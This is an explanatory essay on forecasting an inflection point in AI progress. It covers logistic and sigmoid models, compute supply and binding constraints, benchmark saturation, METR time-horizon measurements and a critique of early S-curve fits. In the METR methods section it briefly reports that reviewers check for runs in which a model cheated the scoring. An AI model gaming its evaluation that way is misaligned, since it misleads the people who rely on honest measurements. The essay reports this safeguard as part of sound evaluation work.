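# Finding the inflection point in AI progress: which constraints could end exponential growth, and when

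## Exponential growth, S-curves and the inputs to AI progress

A growing quantity reaches its inflection point when its increase per unit of time stops growing and starts to shrink. Forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) look for this point because AI progress has so far depended on inputs that multiply every year. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that keeps public databases on the industry, tracks training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. For the most advanced language models, training compute has grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020. Five years at that pace multiplies compute by about 3,000. Ten more would multiply it by a further factor of nearly 10 million, which no plausible supply of chips, electricity or money could support. Growth in compute therefore has to slow at some point, but it is much less clear when, or how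 much progress in AI capabilities would slow with it.

### The logistic curve

Growth is exponential when a quantity's increase is proportional to its present size, so that it doubles in the same time however large it has become. The Belgian mathematician Pierre François Verhulst, working on population growth in the 1830s and 1840s, added a ceiling. His logistic equation is still the usual starting point:

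y′ = k(1 − y/L)y

Here y is the quantity, y′ is its increase per unit of time, and L is the ceiling, which y approaches but never passes. The constant k is the proportional increase per unit of time while y is still tiny compared with L. The bracket is the unused share of the ceiling. It starts near 1, when growth is almost exponential, and shrinks toward 0 as y approaches L.

The increase y′ depends on the product of y, which rises, and the bracket, which falls. That product is largest when y is half of L, which is the inflection point. The monthly increases grow until then and shrink afterwards.

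Dividing both sides by y gives a proportional growth rate of k(1 − y/L), which falls from the start. Most charts of AI compute use a logarithmic axis, on which the slope of the line is this growth rate. A pure exponential is a straight line on such a chart, while a logistic curve flattens continuously, with no S shape or inflection point. Seeing the inflection point requires plotting the same data on a linear axis.

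Epoch AI estimates that total AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, doubling every 7 months. For a quantity that starts out growing at this rate, the equation gives the following path.

| Share of ceiling | Time from inflection point | Doubling time at that moment's pace | Added per month, as share of ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 46 months before | 7.1 months | 0.1% |
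| 10% | 22 months before | 7.8 months | 0.9% |
| 25% | 11 months before | 9.3 months | 1.9% |
| 50% | 0 | 14 months | 2.5% |
| 75% | 11 months after | 28 months | 1.9% |
| 90% | 22 months after | 70 months | 0.9% |

At 10% of the ceiling the doubling time has lengthened by less than a month, a change that ordinary noise in the data would hide. Yet the quantity reaches half its ceiling only 22 months later, and by then the doubling time is 14 months. (That figure describes the pace at that instant. A quantity at half its ceiling never actually doubles again.)

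The logistic is the simplest S-curve, and real growth may slow later and more sharply than a logistic does, or less evenly. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) shows that logistic forecasts can also mislead, because the ceiling L can hardly be estimated from early data, even when the growth rate k can be estimated well.

### Stocks and flows

The installed base of AI chips is a stock, and the chips that manufacturers add each quarter are a flow. If we ignore chips that wear out, the flow equals the stock's increase each quarter, so the stock reaches its inflection point when the flow peaks. If the flow levels off without falling, the stock keeps growing in a straight line.

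Suppose installed computing capacity triples in a year, from 1 unit to 3, which means deliveries of 2 units. If deliveries then stay at 2 units a year, capacity goes to 5, then 7, then 9, and its annual growth drops from 200% to 67%, 40% and 29%. Capacity still rises every year, but the next tripling takes three years instead of one. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) notes that flat capital expenditure (capex), here spending on chips and data centers, could likewise keep enlarging the stock of compute for years.

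Flows are also easy to misread. On Epoch AI's estimates, Nvidia, the largest designer of AI chips, sold about 791,000 of its H100 and H200 chips in the third quarter of 2024 and about 681,000 in the fourth. But it also sold about 200,000 of the newer and faster B200 in the fourth quarter, so combined sales of the three chips rose. Analysts avoid this problem by converting chip counts to H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's method is to divide each chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by that of an H100 and multiply by the number of chips. One million of Google's TPUv7 chips, each about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 on this measure, count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

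### Three curves under one name

People who talk about "AI progress" slowing or speeding up may mean any of three curves: physical inputs, effective compute or measured capability.

The physical inputs are chips, power, money and the computing capacity they buy, and hard limits apply to them directly. Computing capacity is used mainly for training new models and for inference, which is running a trained model to produce output. Even for these inputs, measured growth depends on the choice of unit. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the capacity to run AI agents (models that carry out long tasks in many steps) grew 4.6-fold in a year when raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

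Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the gain from algorithmic progress, which is improvement in methods that makes it possible to reach the same capability with less compute. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) write it as A × C in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, where C is training compute and A is an algorithmic multiplier. For example, if C grows fourfold a year and A grows threefold, effective compute grows twelvefold. If C stopped growing, effective compute would still triple each year as long as A kept growing at the same rate.

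Algorithmic progress might not keep its pace, because researchers test new methods by running experiments, which also need scarce chips. In the model of Whitfill and colleagues, a slowdown in compute therefore eventually slows algorithmic progress too. Multiplying compute by algorithmic efficiency is also a simplification, because many innovations help more in larger training runs. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a made-up example of a design change that improves efficiency 1.1-fold in a run of 10^20 FLOP and fourfold in a run of 10^25. If that pattern is common, a developer whose training runs stop growing also misses some of the algorithmic gains that larger runs would have brought. What is counted as algorithmic progress usually includes better training data. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and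 Han, 2026) reports small-scale tests of public methods from 2019 to 2025, in which data accounted for over three times as much of the efficiency gain as model design did.

Measured capability is what tests of finished models show. Scaling laws connect it to compute. A language model first learns by predicting text, a stage known as pretraining, and researchers have found that its average error at this task, the loss, falls smoothly and predictably as training compute rises. In outline,

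loss = E + a/C^b

where E is a floor that no amount of compute removes, and a and b are constants that researchers estimate from experiments. If b is 0.1, an illustrative value, each tenfold increase in compute removes about a fifth of the error above the floor. Equal proportional improvements thus cost equal multiples of compute, which is why developers have needed exponential growth in compute just to keep improving at a steady rate. The regularity is good enough for planning: Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, writes as Anthropic's chief science officer that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. It does not cover the reinforcement learning that follows, in which a model learns from rewards for good results.

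Whitfill and colleagues found a similar pattern in a measure closer to practical work, the time horizon devised by the evaluation organization METR. A model's time horizon is the time a skilled human needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. Within two families of openly available models, time horizon plotted against training compute made a roughly straight line on logarithmic axes over about four orders of magnitude, with some flattening at the top. The researchers acknowledge that two families are thin evidence.

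Growth in computing capacity can slow while growth in capability does not, because many factors lie between chips and test scores. By Epoch AI's count, new AI computing capacity grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since. Yet the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale, has climbed almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. Epoch AI links the timing to heavier use of reinforcement learning and to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Pretraining progress also sped up in 2026, without a comparable jump in the supply of new chips. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) report in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the log-perplexity of OpenAI's models, a form of loss, has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022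 through 2025.

Test scores can also show a false slowdown. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) reports that most AI tests saturate within years or even months. Scores on a test with a maximum of 100% must flatten as models approach that limit, regardless of how their underlying ability is changing.

### The binding constraint

A data center needs chips, memory, electricity, cooling and funding, and more of one does little to make up for a shortage of another. An operator with enough chips to draw 10 gigawatts but a grid connection for 6 can run only 6 gigawatts' worth, even if it orders more chips. Power is then the binding constraint, meaning that relaxing any other limit has no effect. If the utility raises the connection to 12 gigawatts, chips become the binding constraint.

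The L in the logistic equation is therefore rarely fixed. It depends on which constraint binds at the time, and builders spend heavily to raise it. Growth can pause at one limit and resume when that limit is lifted, so correctly identifying a shortage doesn't show that it will end exponential growth.

The binding constraint for a single company can also differ from the one for the industry. Epoch AI tentatively estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together probably used 15% to 20% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025. In principle, they could obtain the rest by outbidding other users. If they began with 20% and quadrupled their compute each year while the world's tripled, they would double their share in about two and a half years and hold about 80% within five. World production would then become their binding constraint, and their compute could grow little faster than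 the world's total stock. Growth in their compute, one of the fastest trends in AI, would therefore slow even if chip production had not slowed.

Some inputs can partly substitute for one another, so how much a shortage of one constrains progress is a matter of degree. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) models AI research this way, with software progress proportional to research labor to the power 0.55 times research compute to the power 0.45. In this model, doubling compute alone raises the pace of progress by about 37%, while doubling both inputs doubles it. A shortage of either input slows research without stopping it.

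### Why the date matters

Developers and their suppliers commit money long before they know whether growth will continue. Epoch AI expected AI capex to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026. Much of that goes into buildings, power supplies and chip orders with a long lead time, the gap between deciding to build capacity and being able to use it. A company that wrongly expects growth to continue ends up with idle data centers and debt, while one that expects a slowdown too early loses its place in the queue for chips.

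The date of the inflection point affects how long governments have to write rules and which rules will work. Some proposals would require developers to report any training run above a set number of FLOP. If physical compute flattened while algorithmic progress continued, models below the threshold would keep getting more capable, and the rule would miss more of the models it was meant to cover. Officials also lack much of the relevant data, which is held inside companies. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing regular figures, including on how a developer divides its compute.

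Safety researchers need time to learn to understand and control AI systems before those systems become much more capable. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed a way to create that time. As Kaplan describes it, each developer would commit not to cross agreed limits, based on loss and other measurements, until its ability to understand and monitor AI behavior had reached a set milestone. A shortage of power or chips could also provide time, possibly a good deal of it, without any agreement. When Whitfill and colleagues applied their model to OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute growth slows after about 2028, the projected arrival of AI that succeeds at month-long tasks half the time moved from 2029 to 2033. Capabilities have since risen above the trend the model started from, so the four-year gap is more informative than either date.

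## Choosing what to measure

A forecast of an inflection point has to specify which quantity will reach it. Different measures of the same progress can reach inflection points at very different times, and some do so because of how they are designed. The clearest example is the score on a benchmark, a standard set of tasks for comparing AI models.

### Why test scores trace an S-curve

A simple formula from educational testing gives each model an ability and each test a difficulty:

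score = 1/(1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

A model whose ability equals a test's difficulty gets half the answers right. Each additional unit of ability multiplies the ratio of right answers to wrong ones by about 2.7. Suppose ability rises by one unit every six months, and two tests have difficulties of 4 and 8.

| Month | Ability | Score on easier test | Gain (points) | Score on harder test | Gain (points) |
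|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 12% | – | 0.2% | – |
| 6 | 3 | 27% | 15 | 0.7% | 0.4 |
| 12 | 4 | 50% | 23 | 1.8% | 1.1 |
| 18 | 5 | 73% | 23 | 4.7% | 2.9 |
| 24 | 6 | 88% | 15 | 12% | 7 |
| 30 | 7 | 95% | 7 | 27% | 15 |
| 36 | 8 | 98% | 3 | 50% | 23 |

In the last six months, scores rise by 3 points on the easier test and 23 on the harder one, though ability has risen at the same pace throughout. An analyst with only one of these tests would report a plateau or a takeoff, depending on which test it was. Each score reaches its inflection point when ability passes the test's difficulty, so the date depends on how hard the designers made the questions.

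In principle, an analyst can undo the distortion by converting the score to log odds, ln(score/(1 − score)), which equal ability minus difficulty and rise here in a straight line. But near the top of the range, a few questions decide the result. On a 200-question test, 98% and 99% differ by two answers, and if 2% of the questions are faulty, no model can reliably beat 98%. Guessing distorts the bottom of the range. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gives the example of four-option multiple-choice questions, on which random answers score 25%.

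Benchmarks also differ in how steeply scores rise with ability, and the steep ones saturate soonest. Epoch AI says a benchmark usually lasts one to three years, which is too short to track a long-run trend with a single test.

### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR replaces the percentage with the length of task that a model can complete, which has no upper limit. To measure a task's length, METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, to do the task as fast as they can. The length is the geometric mean of their successful times. The model then attempts each task six times, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, and reviewers check for runs in which it cheated the scoring.

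The last step is to fit a curve to the successes and failures. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write it as

ln(p/(1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

where p is the model's chance of success and t is the human time. This is the test-score formula again, with the logarithm of human time standing in for difficulty. A higher α means a more able model, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the t at which the right-hand side equals zero. For the 80% time horizon it must equal ln 4, because success is then four times as likely as failure.

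OpenAI's GPT-5, released in 2025, had a time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% reliability and 25 minutes at 80%, according to METR figures relayed in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). Requiring 80% reliability thus cut the time horizon by a factor of 5.5. The two figures also imply that each doubling of task length divided GPT-5's odds of success by about 1.8, so it would succeed about 36% of the time on tasks twice as long as its 50% time horizon. The choice of threshold changes the level of the time horizon a great deal but its trend very little, partly because both figures come from the same two-parameter curve. METR therefore warns against treating them as independent estimates.

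A time horizon of two hours refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long the model works. AI agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The human times come from people new to the task, so a two-hour task is closer to two hours of a freelancer's work than of an experienced employee's.

### What METR has found

Ziegler, Barnes, Chan and colleagues (2025), who introduced the method, measured a time horizon of about 50 minutes for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet in March 2025. Time horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*,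 relays a looser description of tasks that take a person about a work week. The 2025 and 2026 levels come from different sets of tasks, so the fitted trend is a better guide to the pace than comparing the two levels.

The doubling time of AI time horizons matters more than their length for finding an inflection point, and it is also more robust. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked METR's analysis to allow for failed human attempts and uncertain human times. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, while a plausible systematic error in the human times could shift the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people, a possible bias that has not been tested.

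The trend holds mainly for software work that a program can grade. METR found similar time horizons in mathematics, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight. Its November update added tasks that call for judgment, and models did much worse on these. METR's staff found none of the model-designed evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 did improve at evaluation design, where they were rated "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. There are too few of these tasks to support a trend.

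Time horizons measured on work inside AI companies are lower still. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons at 80% success on real tasks at OpenAI and Google with estimates extrapolated from METR's chart. The estimates were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Faisal puts OpenAI's figure at about 16 minutes, after an adjustment, and Google's at 9 minutes. Part of the gap is expected, because employees' tasks depend on context that METR deliberately removes, and because Naam's estimates convert scores on another index into time horizons. Naam's finding about growth is more relevant to an inflection point: from June to October 2026, OpenAI's internal time horizon grew much more slowly than the extrapolations predicted. Progress on real work could therefore slow while METR's chart stays on trend.

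### Running out of long tasks

METR's measure has no upper limit in principle, but the supply of tasks limits it in practice. In January, METR (2026) expanded its suite to 228 tasks, 31 of which take people eight hours or more. It had timed people on only 5 of those 31 and relied on estimates for the rest.

Long tasks are scarce because they are expensive. METR typically has about four people attempt each task, so a 30-hour task takes about 120 hours of skilled labor, and failed attempts provide no completion time. Designers also have to find a single piece of work that cannot be divided among people. A thousand one-hour math problems do not make a 1,000-hour task, because many people could each take a few. The task must require no outside help, although most projects that take people months involve working with others, and it must have an answer that a program can check. Because developers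 can train models on almost anything a program can grade, even a well-made task may overstate what a model can do on other work.

Suppose a suite's longest tasks take 16 hours, and successive models have time horizons of 16, 32, 64, 128, 256 and 512 hours. With GPT-5's slope, their success rates on those tasks would be 50%, 64%, 76%, 84%, 91% and 94%. Each doubling of the time horizon adds less than the one before, from 14 points for the first to about 4 for the last. If the suite has 31 such tasks, the last model would solve about one more than its predecessor.

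The first symptom is wide error bars. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66. In May 2026 METR labeled all measurements above 16 hours unreliable. Continuing to use such a suite could produce a false plateau, because a few faulty or impossible tasks would hold the estimates down no matter how capable later models became. METR built harder tasks instead, but for most of them it had to estimate how long humans would take rather than measure it.

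The trend in time horizons could also bend because difficulty does not rise evenly with task length. Nguyen and Fithian reanalyzed METR's results for 26 AI models and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI. Extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Beyond 30 hours, where they think the benchmark would be hard to extend, difficulty might level off again or climb steeply. Time horizons would then grow faster or slower even if underlying ability kept improving at the same pace. This matters less for the trend over the present range, because a direct estimate of each model's ability, once rescaled, almost exactly reproduces METR's chart.

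### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI deals with saturation by combining many benchmarks into one index, so that harder tests can keep measuring progress after older ones saturate. Each benchmark has its own logistic curve, which gives the expected score of a model at any value of the index. The benchmarks can be combined because the sets of models tested on them overlap. If older models were tested on benchmarks A and B and newer ones on B and C, the results on B show how hard C is compared with A, and so how the newest models compare with the oldest.

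METR's scale uses hours, a unit anyone can understand. The index has broader coverage, but its points have no meaning outside the scale. The best score on the index has risen in a straight line since September 2024, by 14 points a year according to Epoch AI, compared with 6 points a year for models that do not reason at length before answering.

The index's straight line is compatible with METR's exponential time horizon, because in METR's formula a steady rise in ability multiplies the time horizon by a constant factor. If the index's pace halved, a doubling time of 3.6 months would become 7.2 months. Monthly gains in hours would drop by half and then start growing again, so a clear slowdown in the index would cause only a temporary dip in those gains.

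So far the index has bent only upward, with its pace nearly doubling in April 2024. Epoch AI also finds a smaller acceleration, of 40%, in METR's series in October 2024. A more recent METR study, summarized in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), estimated that capabilities at Anthropic have been advancing about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half. The interval runs from about 1.3 to 3 times, so the acceleration is much better established than its size.

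The choice of tests affects how general the speedup appears. Epoch AI found acceleration on three measures that lean heavily on programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers and developers have concentrated their training. It found none on WeirdML V2, a test that models take without external tools, but that test has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which is too little to rule out an acceleration.

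In November 2026 Epoch AI changed the index to a Bayesian model, which starts from stated assumptions about plausible values, updates them with the test results, and gives a range of probable values for each ability instead of a single best fit. This helps most with new AI models that have taken few tests. A change of method can also change past scores, so a forecaster should not join values from the old and new versions into one series, because the join could look like a bend.

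Equal steps on the index need not mean equal steps in usefulness, because the index reflects the odds of success on tests, while a tool's value often depends on whether its success rate passes a threshold. Going from 50% to 80% success multiplies the odds by four, and so does going from 98% to 99.5%. In a job of 50 steps that must all succeed, the first improvement leaves the chance of finishing near zero, while the second raises it from 36% to 78%. METR similarly notes that some tasks are not worth automating unless AI succeeds at least 98% of the time, and that doubling the time horizon, its own measure, does not double the share of work that AI can take over.

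### Comparing the measures

A forecast that "AI progress will slow by 2029" could be true on one of these measures and false on another. Later data can settle a more specific forecast, such as "METR's 50% time horizon will take more than seven months to double", provided METR's task suite still contains plenty of tasks that models fail. Revenue and compute avoid the problems of test design, but they are less direct measures of what models can do.

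| Measure | Built-in ceiling | What a bend would most likely mean |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark score | Yes: 100%, or less if some questions are faulty | Models have passed the test's level of difficulty |
| Time horizon | None in principle; in practice, the longest tasks with trustworthy human times | Slower progress on checkable software work, or a shortage of hard tasks |
| Composite index | None while harder benchmarks keep joining | Slower progress on the kinds of test included, or a change in the mix or method |
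| Revenue | None in the unit, though customers' budgets set a limit | Weaker demand, lower prices or too little computing capacity to serve customers, with or without a change in capability |
| Compute | None in the unit; chips, power and money set the limits | Slower supply or investment, while algorithmic progress may keep capabilities growing |

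## Looking for the bend in past data

Fitting an S-curve to a measure's history is an unreliable way to date an inflection point that has not happened yet. Curve-fitting software will nearly always return a date, but before the bend, that date mostly reflects noise in the latest data and the analyst's choice of curve, and it tends to be too early.

### Why early data do not reveal the ceiling

Sandberg and colleagues write the general S-curve as

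y′ = k · H(y) · y

The damping term H replaces the bracket (1 − y/L) in the logistic equation. Like the bracket, it falls from 1 to 0 as y approaches the ceiling L, but it need not fall in a straight line. Early data give a good estimate of the growth rate k, because y is growing at almost exactly that rate, but they contain almost no information about H, which is still close to 1.

Even on a logistic curve, the bend is hard to detect. The curve falls below its initial exponential by a percentage equal to the share of the ceiling reached so far, so it is 10% below at a tenth of the ceiling and 50% below at the inflection point. Measurements of AI are rarely precise enough to show this. In a March review of its modeling assumptions, METR (2026) said its time horizon estimates were often uncertain by a factor of two in either direction. A model measured right at the inflection point could therefore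 still appear to be on the initial exponential.

Combining many models reduces the noise, but that helps only if the analyst knows the shape of the curve. Sandberg and colleagues give an example in which even perfect data would be useless:

H(y) = min(1, 2 − 2y/L)

Here growth is purely exponential until y reaches L/2. Damping then begins and y′ immediately starts to fall, so the inflection point comes without warning. Curves with ceilings of 10 and 1,000 are identical until y reaches 5. If y doubles every seven months, their inflection points are almost four years apart, and no measurement made before the first could show which curve is right.

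Some limits don't slow growth until they are reached, so early data doesn't reveal them. A grid connection, for example, doesn't slow a data center's growth until the data center uses all of the connection's capacity. Early data can also come from an unrepresentative group. Sandberg and colleagues simulated epidemics in which a tenth of the population differed from the rest in immunity and incubation period. Two epidemics with quite different settings had matching case counts for 18 days and then diverged sharply. Sales to early enthusiasts may likewise reveal little about how many other people will buy a technology.

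Fits to early data also consistently place the inflection point too early. Sandberg and colleagues fitted logistic curves to a simulated epidemic at successive dates, and the estimated inflection point kept moving forward with the date of the forecast until the real one arrived. The data rule out a bend well in the past but barely constrain one far in the future, so a few low readings at the end can be enough to place it in the present. Because a logistic curve bends at half its ceiling, the estimated ceiling is then near twice the current value. Sandberg and colleagues suggest treating such an estimate as a lower bound, unless there is reason to think damping sets in early.

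Their main remedy is to use knowledge from outside the data. In one simulation, they drew five noisy points from the early part of a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1, estimated the ceiling, and repeated this 500 times. The average estimate was 0.88 when they treated the growth rate as unknown and 1.04 when they supplied it. Individual estimates were far less reliable than these averages. The analysis also assumed that the curve was logistic and that its ceiling was no higher than 2, and no one knows nearly that much about AI.

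### A bend dated to June 2025

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argued in February that METR's data did not support exponential growth. They took the 15 models that METR had labeled state of the art, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, and fitted the curve

h = γ · σ(δ₁d + δ₂)

where h is a model's time horizon, d is its release date and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) is the sigmoid, another name for the logistic curve. The ceiling is γ, while δ₁ and δ₂ set the steepness and date of the bend. The best fit put the inflection point at June 6, 2025, eight months before the paper appeared. Its mean squared error, the average squared gap between curve and data, was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. In METR's units these figures correspond to typical misses of about 5 and 18 minutes.

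The researchers acknowledge that they calculated these errors in-sample, on the same data they used to fit the curves, and that their models have more parameters than METR's. They also call the comparison of errors unfair, because each fitting method minimizes a different kind of error. They say they aimed to show that forecasts of exponential growth are fragile, and they consider continued exponential growth plausible. A later version for the machine learning conference ICML has a firmer title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*.

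METR considered a logistic curve and rejected it. It says that it has seen no evidence of growth slowing, and that small differences in early data from an S-curve can produce wildly different estimates of the ceiling. Sandberg and colleagues describe the same problem, which is a reason to doubt confident forecasts of a plateau but doesn't rule one out.

### Successive S-curves

Ge and colleagues also offer a reason why growth that has looked exponential might soon stop. Their second model treats capability as the product of two technologies, base models and reasoning, the second of which took off with OpenAI's o1 in September 2024:

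h = γ₁ · b · (1 + γ₂ · r)

Both b, for base models, and r, for reasoning, are sigmoids in time, and r is zero for models that do not reason. The fit put the inflection point for base models at November 21, 2024 and for reasoning at June 6, 2026. In this fit, overall capability would follow METR's trend until about July 2026 and then level off. The mean squared error was 204, compared with 2,875 when exponentials replaced the sigmoids and 27 for the single sigmoid.

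A theorem in the paper extends the idea to any number of technologies. Suppose capability is the product of n sigmoids that bend one after another, α units of time apart:

f(x) = σ(x − α) · σ(x − 2α) · … · σ(x − nα), with α at least 2

Before time 0, f grows in proportion to e^(nx). Once the last technology has passed its inflection point, f is at least a quarter of its ceiling and can no longer even quadruple. In between, it is roughly

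f(x) ≈ exp(−(α/2)(n − x/α)²)

Because the technologies multiply one another, capability keeps growing as long as any of them is still immature, but the growth is only loosely exponential. Differentiating the logarithm of this expression gives a growth rate of n − x/α, which falls by 1 each time a technology matures. With five technologies, the growth rate drops from 5 to 4 to 3, so doubling times lengthen long before the last one matures. The doubling time of AI time horizons has instead fallen from about seven months to under four. A fixed set of technologies that all start improving at once therefore describes the data poorly. New ones have to arrive along the way, as reasoning does in the two-part model.

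Suppose each new technology multiplies capability by ten over two years and then stops improving. If each one starts when the previous one stops, capability grows about 3.2-fold a year. If the next one doesn't arrive, growth stops, and nothing in the earlier data would have shown that it was about to. Ge and colleagues accept that the forecast then depends on whether to expect another breakthrough as large as reasoning, a question that curve fitting cannot answer.

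The sequence did end for the airspeed record. Scott Alexander describes it in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (2026) as three or four generations of technology, beginning with propellers and then turbojets, each of which improved until it reached its limits. The record has stood at about 3,500 km/h ever since. Alexander attributes the final plateau to economics and regulation as well as technical limits, because nobody had enough reason to pay for the next generation.

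### How the forecasts fared

The paper does not give the ceiling of the single sigmoid, but METR's data allow an estimate. A sigmoid reaches half its ceiling at the inflection point. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) lists 94 minutes for o3 (released in April 2025) and 109 minutes for Grok 4 (released that July), both near the inflection point, so the ceiling must have been around 200 minutes.

METR had already published a higher figure seven weeks before the date on the paper. On December 19, 2025, it added Claude Opus 4.5, which was not among the 15 models, at 289 minutes. The 95% interval for that estimate started at 110 minutes, so it could not refute the sigmoid on its own, but stronger results soon followed. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives METR's corrected figures for GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6.

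| Model | METR published | 50% time horizon | Multiple of a 200-minute ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | 4.8 hours | 1.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | February 2026 | 5.9 hours | 1.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 hours | 3.6 |
| Best public models | November 2026 | up to 27 hours | 8 |

Only the first row uses the same tasks as the data that Ge and colleagues fitted. METR's new task suite in January raised GPT-5's time horizon from 138 to 214 minutes, which by itself would put it above the ceiling. But the gap for Claude Opus 4.6 is too large for the change of tasks to explain. In its March review, METR found that leaving out publicly available tasks would cut that model's time horizon by 40%, and that correcting for noise in the human times might cut it by 0% to 60%, which would still leave at least 4.8 hours.

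Measured growth was also faster than the exponential that Ge and colleagues were criticizing. At METR's original pace, doubling every 196 days, time horizons would have grown from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's level to about four hours by late February 2026.

The two-part model has done little better. It predicted that capability would level off after mid-2026, but in November Kinniment and colleagues still found time horizons doubling about every 3.6 months. The estimate that the pace of progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled since October 2025 is also evidence against a leveling off, but it is weaker. METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

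The curve failed so quickly despite its small error partly because of the scale on which Ge and colleagues measured that error. METR fits its trend to the logarithm of the time horizon, so a 10% miss counts the same for every model. Ge and colleagues fit their sigmoid by minimizing squared error in raw minutes. A 10% miss is about 17 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which has a time horizon of 173 minutes, but only half a minute for the original GPT-4, which has a horizon of 5.4 minutes. After squaring, the newer model's miss counts about 1,000 times as much.

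The earlier models therefore had almost no influence on the curve. Predicting zero minutes for both 2023 versions of GPT-4 would have added only about 7 to the mean squared error. In effect, the researchers fitted three parameters to the handful of models released from late 2024 onward, whose time horizons in minutes happened to rise in a fairly straight line. METR's exponential was fitted to the proportional growth of models going back to 2019, but it was then scored on its errors in minutes. The comparison would have been fairer if the researchers had also fitted an exponential in raw minutes.

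A raw scale can suit someone planning to use the newest models, who may care more about minutes than proportions. But a fit that depends on so few models needs testing on others.

### Testing curves on data they have not seen

Epoch AI ran such a test in April 2026. It fitted eight curves to each of four measures: the Epoch Capabilities Index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, a combined index of math tests, and a measure built from WeirdML V2. For time horizons, it first fitted the curves to data up to January 2024. It then compared each curve's predictions with the results of later models, mainly those released in the following six months, added one more model to the fitting data, and repeated the process. A curve that fits the noise in past results does badly on this test because the noise in later results will be different.

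Using this test, Epoch AI found that progress has sped up on every measure except WeirdML V2, where a single straight line fit best. The evidence was strong for the other three measures. Two straight lines fit them best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, with the reasoning line rising two to three times as fast. For time horizons, where a straight line in the logarithm already means exponential growth, this implies a shift to a faster exponential. The conclusion held across four ways of preparing the data, including one that used only record-setting models and one that used the main releases of three large developers. Several smoothly accelerating curves fit nearly as well as the two lines, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate.

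This is much better evidence than an in-sample fit, but it tests something narrower than whether a bend is coming. None of the eight is an S-curve or any other curve that levels off toward a ceiling. Two of them, the pair of lines and a line with one possible break, could have captured a drop to a slower steady pace, but not a gradual flattening. Holding back data also doesn't remove all hindsight. Epoch AI already knew about reasoning models when it gave them their own line, and a forecaster in early 2024 would probably not have included that curve.

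### Premature calls and the persistence rule

Forecasts of other trends have also predicted the end of growth too early, in some cases for decades. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert predicted that world oil production would peak between 1985 and 2000. Sandberg and colleagues document repeated forecasts of an imminent peak since then, but production has continued to rise. They also cite a July 2020 paper that predicted a total of 14.12 million COVID-19 infections worldwide. By September 2021 the count was at least ten times as high.

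Alexander adds two examples. The International Energy Agency's *World Energy Outlook* repeatedly predicted that additions of solar power would level off, but deployment kept growing at the same rate. United Nations demographers made a similar mistake by repeatedly predicting that falling birth rates would flatten. South Korea's birth rate may finally have flattened in 2025, but Colombia's and Chile's were still falling.

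These examples show that calling a bend too early is a common mistake, but they can't show how common, because Sandberg and colleagues and Alexander chose forecasts that had failed. Hubbert's forecast for oil production in the United States alone held for decades. Production peaked in 1970, as he had predicted, and passed that level only when shale drilling opened up new supplies. The shale boom is an example of a second S-curve starting after the first had flattened.

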